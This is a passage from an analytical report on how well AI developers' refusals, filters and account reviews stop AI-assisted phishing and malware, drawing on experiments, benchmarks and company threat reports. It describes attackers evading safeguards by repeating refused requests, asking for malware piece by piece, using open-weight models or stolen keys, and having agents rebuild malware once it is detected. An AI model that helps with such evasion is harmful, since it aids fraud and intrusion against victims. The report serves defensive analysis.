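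By the 2024 experiment, the group had a working system. The researchers estimated that each email took 30 minutes for an expert and one minute for the automated system. They added one cent per email for sending and four cents for using the AI models. The saving depends on what the attacker's time is worth and whether the calculation includes the cost of building the system.

| Assumptions | Cost per email by hand | Cost per email with AI | Saving |
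|---|---|---|---|
| Average US wage ($34.55 an hour) | $17.29 | $0.63 | 96% |
| Average global wage ($2.25 an hour) | $1.14 | $0.09 | 92% |
| Average US wage, with the cost of building the system spread over 10,000 emails | $17.29 | $2.24 | 87% |

The researchers estimated that building the system took 260 hours, worth $16,120. If an attacker at the US wage had to pay that, the saving would reach 95% only after the system had sent about 68,000 emails. Someone who bought or copied a finished system would reach 95% much sooner. This may be why O'Neill and Heiding (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, put the possible saving at up to 99% "at scale."

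The 95% is therefore mainly a saving in time spent researching a target and writing an email. It leaves out the work of turning a click into money, such as using a stolen password or moving the funds.

These costs also show why refusals alone will not make phishing expensive. If a model refused nine requests out of ten and the attacker kept trying, the cost of using the model would rise from four cents to at most 40 cents per email. That is still less than the $1.14 it would cost to pay someone the average global wage to write the email by hand.

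### What developers prohibit and measure

Developers' policies prohibit phishing. Anthropic told Reuters that its rules forbid using Claude for scams and that it has banned people who tried. OpenAI said that its models refuse requests that break its fraud rules and that its investigators cut off violators. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported that the model had written a phishing email. But the safeguards that developers describe in most detail are not always the ones that apply to phishing. For example, Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 exclude scams with no cyber element.

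In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks it to use software tools to help commit fraud. OpenAI measures this with the safe completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the model's answers and actions comply with company policy. As with its jailbreak tests, OpenAI leaves out the filters and picks difficult cases, so the scores do not reflect ordinary use.

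A higher safe completion rate is an improvement, but it does not necessarily mean that criminals get fewer usable emails. If a model writes an honest-looking charity appeal, the answer will probably count as safe even if the charity does not exist. Astra's refusal rate for cyber jailbreaks also cannot replace a refusal rate for fraud, because OpenAI measured it on a different kind of request. Heiding and Lermen did test requests for fraudulent emails, but on models from 2025.

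Developers also have a commercial reason not to refuse too many requests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

### Whether inconsistent refusals are worth having

The Reuters test supports the view that refusals are too inconsistent to matter. A criminal can repeat a request until the chatbot complies, then send the result to thousands of people. Other requests look harmless on their own. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages and answer victims' questions.

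O'Neill and Heiding also consider the safeguards flimsy, but think they may stop less determined attackers. This is plausible, because most of the chatbots at first refused openly fraudulent requests, and someone acting on impulse might then give up. None of these experiments measured how many people would give up. The researchers and reporters all set out to get past the refusals, so we can learn little from their success about people who would try less hard.

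Refusals could also make bulk phishing harder to automate. An attacker who sends everyone the same email needs the model only once, but email providers can learn to recognize the text. Heiding and Lermen warn that AI weakens this defense by writing a different message for each recipient. But to get 10,000 different messages from a model that refuses 90% of requests, an attacker would have to make about 100,000 requests. The extra fees would be small, but the developer should easily notice 90,000 refusals on one account.

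Refusals may therefore be more useful for flagging suspicious accounts than for stopping attackers. They help in this way only if the developer monitors its accounts and the attacker keeps using the developer's model. An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids both the refusals and the monitoring.

On this evidence, refusals probably stop some careless users and do little against organized fraud. They are still worth keeping for openly fraudulent requests, since honest people rarely make such requests. Much stricter refusals would be hard to justify. Heiding and colleagues point out that they would also restrict legitimate uses, because a good phishing email differs from an honest one only in the sender's intention.

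### What text filters cannot see

Email providers can check whether a message came from the domain it claims to come from, which an AI developer cannot do. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail server adds a cryptographic signature, and the recipient's server checks it against a key published by the owner of the sender's domain. Another standard, DMARC, lets the owner of a domain tell other servers what to do with messages that falsely claim to come from it. If a bank uses both properly, a criminal who can imitate its emails perfectly may still be unable to send them from the bank's address.

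These checks confirm which domain sent a message, but not whether its owner is honest. A criminal can register a domain with a similar name and sign the emails correctly. Heiding and Lermen suggest requiring domain buyers to prove their identity, which would make this harder. Authentication also doesn't stop phishing from a real account that a criminal has taken over, because the emails then come from the correct domain.

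Recipients may also need help interpreting the results. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a small test in which one existing tool displayed the DKIM and DMARC details of phishing emails but did not detect psychological pressure in the text or tell the user what to do. The researchers were comparing it with their own tool, which flagged every phishing email.

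The recipient's email provider can run an AI detector that sees the sender's address as well as the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 51 AI emails for the 2024 experiment, and it flagged all of them when the researchers asked it to rate how suspicious they were. It often cited the sender, which was also the participants' most common reason for suspicion. GPT-4o flagged 15% of the same emails. Screening 1,000 emails cost $3 to $9, depending on the model.

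Claude raised no false alarms in that test, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. Even if Claude wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, it would have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. Hasan and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms would be more common in some other languages. Heiding and Lermen write that attackers can manipulate AI detectors or use the same models to revise an email until it passes.

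Some phishing will get through all of these checks. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study by Czybik and colleagues, advises organizations to assume that personalized phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to limit the damage. A company can watch for logins from unfamiliar places or sudden emails from one account to hundreds of colleagues, and suspend any account involved while it investigates.

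Banks can monitor payments in the same way. One volunteer who clicked in the Reuters test, an 85-year-old retired physician, had previously given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed delivery fees. His bank blocked the $200 charge.

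## Do the safeguards stop malware?

Malicious code gives a filter more to examine than a phishing email does. A program that encrypts every file on a computer, destroys the backups and displays a demand for payment has almost no legitimate use, so a filter can recognize it as malicious without knowing who asked for it or whose computer it will reach.

Most malware is harder to recognize while someone is still writing it, because its parts are mostly ordinary. Software that steals passwords has to read data stored by a browser and send it to a server, but a password manager does the same when it imports a user's old passwords. Malware that controls a computer remotely resembles the software that help desks use to repair employees' laptops. A filter that checks one exchange at a time may not flag any of the parts.

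In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, that were trying to develop password stealers and a remote-control program. IT Brew (2025) quotes the company as saying its models "refused requests that were clearly malicious." But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, the operators then sought help with the code piece by piece.

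Malware can also contain a lot of harmless code. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described two malicious programs that had been used against Ukrainian organizations. Both contained AI-written filler. One checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, probably to look like ordinary administrative software. Code that checks this setting is harmless by itself, so there is no reason for a filter to block a request for it.

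Coding agents open a project's files and run programs as well as write them, which may give a filter more evidence of the user's purpose. A folder that contains stolen passwords or a list of victims reveals more than a single question does. But an agent can also carry out much of the attack itself, so a malicious request that the filter misses does more harm.

### How CyberSecEval tests for malicious code

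Meta's *CyberSecEval*, first published in December 2023, was one of the earliest large public tests of whether models help with cyberattacks. It sends a model 1,000 requests for such help in ten categories taken from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods maintained by the nonprofit MITRE.

People cannot easily grade thousands of answers, so Meta had AI models do it. The models first write an assessment of whether an answer would help someone carry out the attack, then use it to label the answer malicious or benign. The compliance rate is the share of requests that got an answer labeled malicious. The seven models in the first test, from Meta and OpenAI, complied with 52% of requests on average.

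The grader reads the code but does not run it, so an answer can count as compliance even if the program would crash. The rate is therefore a better measure of how often a model complies than of how dangerous its code is.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect compliance rate of zero. To detect this, Meta added a false refusal rate to the second version, in April 2024. It wrote 750 harmless requests that sound suspicious because they concern security, and measured the share each model refused. Most models refused fewer than 15%, but one version of Meta's own Code Llama refused 70%. Average compliance with the malicious requests fell from 52% to 28%, but Meta had tested a different set of models, so the fall does not mean that any particular model had improved.

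The third version, published later in 2024, tested whether a model helps people hack. Meta had 62 volunteers, both experienced hackers and novices, attack a simulated network with and without help from its Llama 3 405B model. The model made no statistically significant difference. This could not have been inferred from a compliance rate, because a model can agree to help and still be of little use. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far better at hacking than Llama 3.

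### Results for newer models

Later tests suggest that models now refuse openly malicious requests fairly reliably, but that the result depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model refused all 150 malicious requests in one coding test. In another, which used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, it refused only about 78% of requests for things like malware and spying software. The second test used different requests and left out the extra safety instructions that Claude Code normally adds, so the agent may not explain the whole gap, but the results show that a perfect score on one set of requests does not guarantee a perfect score on another.

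The 2026 results also depend on the setting. GPT-6 Astra refused most of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the exploit-writing tasks, which stated no criminal purpose.

These experiments do not fully measure what criminals get from a model. An attacker can return the next day with a smaller request, fix code that does not work, and combine answers from several models. Only the models' developers can observe much of this, and they publish some of what they find in threat reports.

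### What Anthropic found on its own accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched the activity on each account to MITRE's catalog.

| What the user sought help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or information | 65% |
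| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Weakening a computer's defenses | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others on the same network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it inside a victim's network. About 80% used Claude Code. But Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the table probably leaves out people who asked for just one script.

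Anthropic also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a user who has written working malware but has no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives that user a score above zero, but it also makes the score a measure of how worrying a case is rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

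The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more users, including unskilled ones, asking for help with live operations.

The number of attack techniques a person used correlated only weakly with their risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The highest-scoring user, a suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, no more than some of the low-risk users did. The group stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of the attack by itself. A safeguard that only counts suspicious requests could easily rank such a group too low.

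### More recent attacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes cases from December 2025 through August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical.

Anthropic disrupted an espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group. The operators had targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They used AI agents to check whether security products had started to detect their malware and, if so, to rebuild it. Antivirus companies have long relied on each new detection to slow attackers down, and this kind of automation shortens the delay.

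Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company and accessed the data of about 200 business customers of another.

Some of the people behind these operations had little experience. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organizations, and one of its automated searches turned up more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to infer who carried it out.

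Google has investigated attacks that involved other companies' models as well as its own. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google does not think the criminals used Gemini. It worked with the tool's developer to fix the flaw, possibly before anyone had exploited it.

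In a case from Google's September report, criminals used a group of AI agents to plan, build and launch a campaign that stole thousands of login details in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, the methods were familiar, but the speed and independence with which the agents combined them were new. Google had not yet seen attackers run a fully automated system that both discovered unknown flaws and exploited them against real targets. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous systems with several agents.

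### Whether filters or later review caught them

Filters did not stop most of these operations at the first request, since operations blocked that early would have left little to report. Guru and colleagues say that automated safeguards and human investigators together identified the 832 accounts, but they do not say how many each found or how many of the users had already obtained working malware.

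Some of the evidence came from outside the chatbot. OpenAI connected the password-stealer accounts to criminal groups partly because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a separate case in which someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. A filter that checks only requests and answers could not have found either connection.

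Behavior over time can also reveal an attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive requests to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. Any one of those requests might have come from a security researcher, but a developer can look for the pattern they form together.

Review after the fact is often too slow to protect the first victims. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen Claude access key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organizations. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Suspending an account after three weeks may protect later targets, but it cannot recover the data already taken.

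Stolen keys also make the review harder, because the activity appears to come from an honest customer. The activist deliberately mixed his traffic with the key owners' traffic. Verified access would not have identified him, since the developer had no reason to doubt the owners' identities.

When companies find misuse, they usually close accounts, warn the victims or the authorities, and change their safeguards. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind several of the operations in its September report and used what it had learned to improve its models' safety systems, according to SecurityBrief US. It also disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, an Android program that queries Gemini for instructions on operating the victim's phone. But PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its access keys remotely, so closing one account may not disable it for long.

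Anthropic has shifted some of the work of catching misuse of its strongest models from later review to filters, and there is some evidence that this helps. It found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos models, and all the attackers in its September report had used the less restricted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. But Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers, and Mythos was open only to approved users. Attackers may also have preferred models they already knew, or Anthropic may not yet have found the ones who used Fable. The result is encouraging, but a year of similar results would be much more convincing.

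### What the reports say about phishing

Phishing appears throughout these reports, usually as one part of a larger operation. The Russian group in Anthropic's September report used AI to choose and register domains, set up servers and send the emails. Its human operators mostly stepped in to adjust the process. The ShinyHunters affiliates used phishing emails and fraudulent phone calls to trick employees into giving them access.

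Attackers also use models to choose their targets. Google found people asking for detailed charts of who worked in the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies. A salesperson might ask for the same chart. If the attacker then writes the email without help, the model has contributed to phishing but produced no text that a filter would recognize as phishing.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing and malware. More recently, OpenAI banned accounts connected to a large scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked it from registering new ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* lists romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls among the operation's schemes. These schemes need a continuing conversation with each victim, so they leave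 far more evidence on an account than a single phishing email does.

In Anthropic's sample, phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year. Criminals may have become less interested in it or moved to other models. They may also have learned to ask for emails that look honest, in which case Anthropic would record less phishing even if the actual amount hadn't changed.

OpenAI claims that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that this comparison relies on OpenAI's internal signals. People who ask whether an email is a scam state their purpose openly, but scammers have good reason to hide theirs, so the true ratio could be much lower than three.

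Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (September 2025) describes a phishing campaign whose attached file contained disguised code that an AI model had probably written. Microsoft's email filters blocked the campaign using signs that the disguise did not hide, such as the sender's behavior and the servers involved. This suggests that email filters can still work when the AI developer's safeguards have failed.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* also states that people clicked on 54% of AI-automated phishing emails and 12% of ordinary ones. These are the percentages from Heiding and colleagues' small 2024 experiment, so they should not count as new evidence.

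### Why the reports cannot give a success rate

A threat report shows that a certain kind of misuse has happened, so it can refute a claim that criminals have no use for a model or that its safeguards stop everyone. But it covers only the misuse that the company caught and chose to publish. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its threat report for June, deals entirely with political propaganda. This does not show that OpenAI's models had stopped receiving requests for malware.

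The number of banned accounts is also hard to interpret, because it can rise either when more people misuse a model or when the developer catches a larger share of them. Suppose 8,000 people misuse a model in one year and the developer catches 10% of them, or 800. If it catches 1,600 the next year, the number of people misusing the model may have doubled, or it may still be 8,000 and the developer now catches 20%.

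The reports omit people who gave up after a refusal, which makes the safeguards look less effective than they are. The reports also omit undetected attackers, which has the opposite effect. Without an estimate of the size of either group, nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevent a large or small share of attacks.

Companies also have an interest in how readers interpret their reports. Reporting the misuse of its own product can embarrass a company, but it can also make the company look vigilant if the report describes how it stopped a spy. Some outside evidence supports these reports. Microsoft published its own account in July 2026 of how the Russian group stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. The phishing accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025 overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. This evidence confirms that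 the attackers were real, but not how much the AI models helped them.

The companies have given different answers to that question. In October 2025, OpenAI said that most bad actors were using AI to do familiar things faster and not gaining new offensive abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had closed much of the gap in labor and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. Much of the difference is probably because models improved a lot in the 11 months between the reports. But neither company could observe what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

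### The claim that half of all malware is AI-assisted

Some writers have tried to measure the problem by counting malware instead of accounts. In their 2025 survey of AI in cybersecurity, Ahi and Valizadeh state that AI-assisted malware accounted for 2% of detections in 2021 and project a rise to 50% in 2025. Their shares for 2022, 2023 and 2024 are 5%, 15% and 30%. With 221.2 million detections projected for 2025, a 50% share would be 110.6 million.

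The source cannot support these numbers. Ahi and Valizadeh attribute them to an almanac that the research company Cybersecurity Ventures published on January 2, 2024, which could contain forecasts for 2024 and 2025 but not counts. They label only the 2025 figure as a projection, but the 2024 figure must be one too if it came from this almanac.

The 2021 figure is doubtful for another reason. Two percent of that year's detections would be about 1.7 million, but few people then had access to any model that could write programs. ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022.

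The survey also does not define AI-assisted malware. It uses "LLM-generated" and "LLM-assisted" for the same numbers, although a program written entirely by a model is very different from one whose author asked a chatbot to fix a line. A narrow definition might include only malware that contacts a model while it runs. Google reported in November 2025 that attackers had begun to use such malware in active operations, so the share in 2021 would have been close to zero under that definition. A broad definition might include any program whose author used AI at all. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers now use AI "in some capacity," so 50% could be too low for 2026 under the broad definition.

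Detections would be the wrong thing to count even with a precise definition, because antivirus software recognizes a malicious file by its contents or behavior, and neither usually reveals who wrote it. Investigators can sometimes guess. Google took the long explanatory notes and invented severity score in the exploit for the administration tool as signs of an AI model. But programmers can delete such notes, and compiling source code into a finished program normally removes them. Some human programmers also write very thorough notes.

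The number of detections can also differ from the number of malicious programs, because antivirus software may find one program on thousands of computers. Suppose criminals release 100 malicious programs, 10 of them written with AI. If antivirus software detects each of those 10 on 9,000 computers and each of the other 90 on 1,000, both groups produce 90,000 detections. AI would then account for half of the detections but only a tenth of the programs.
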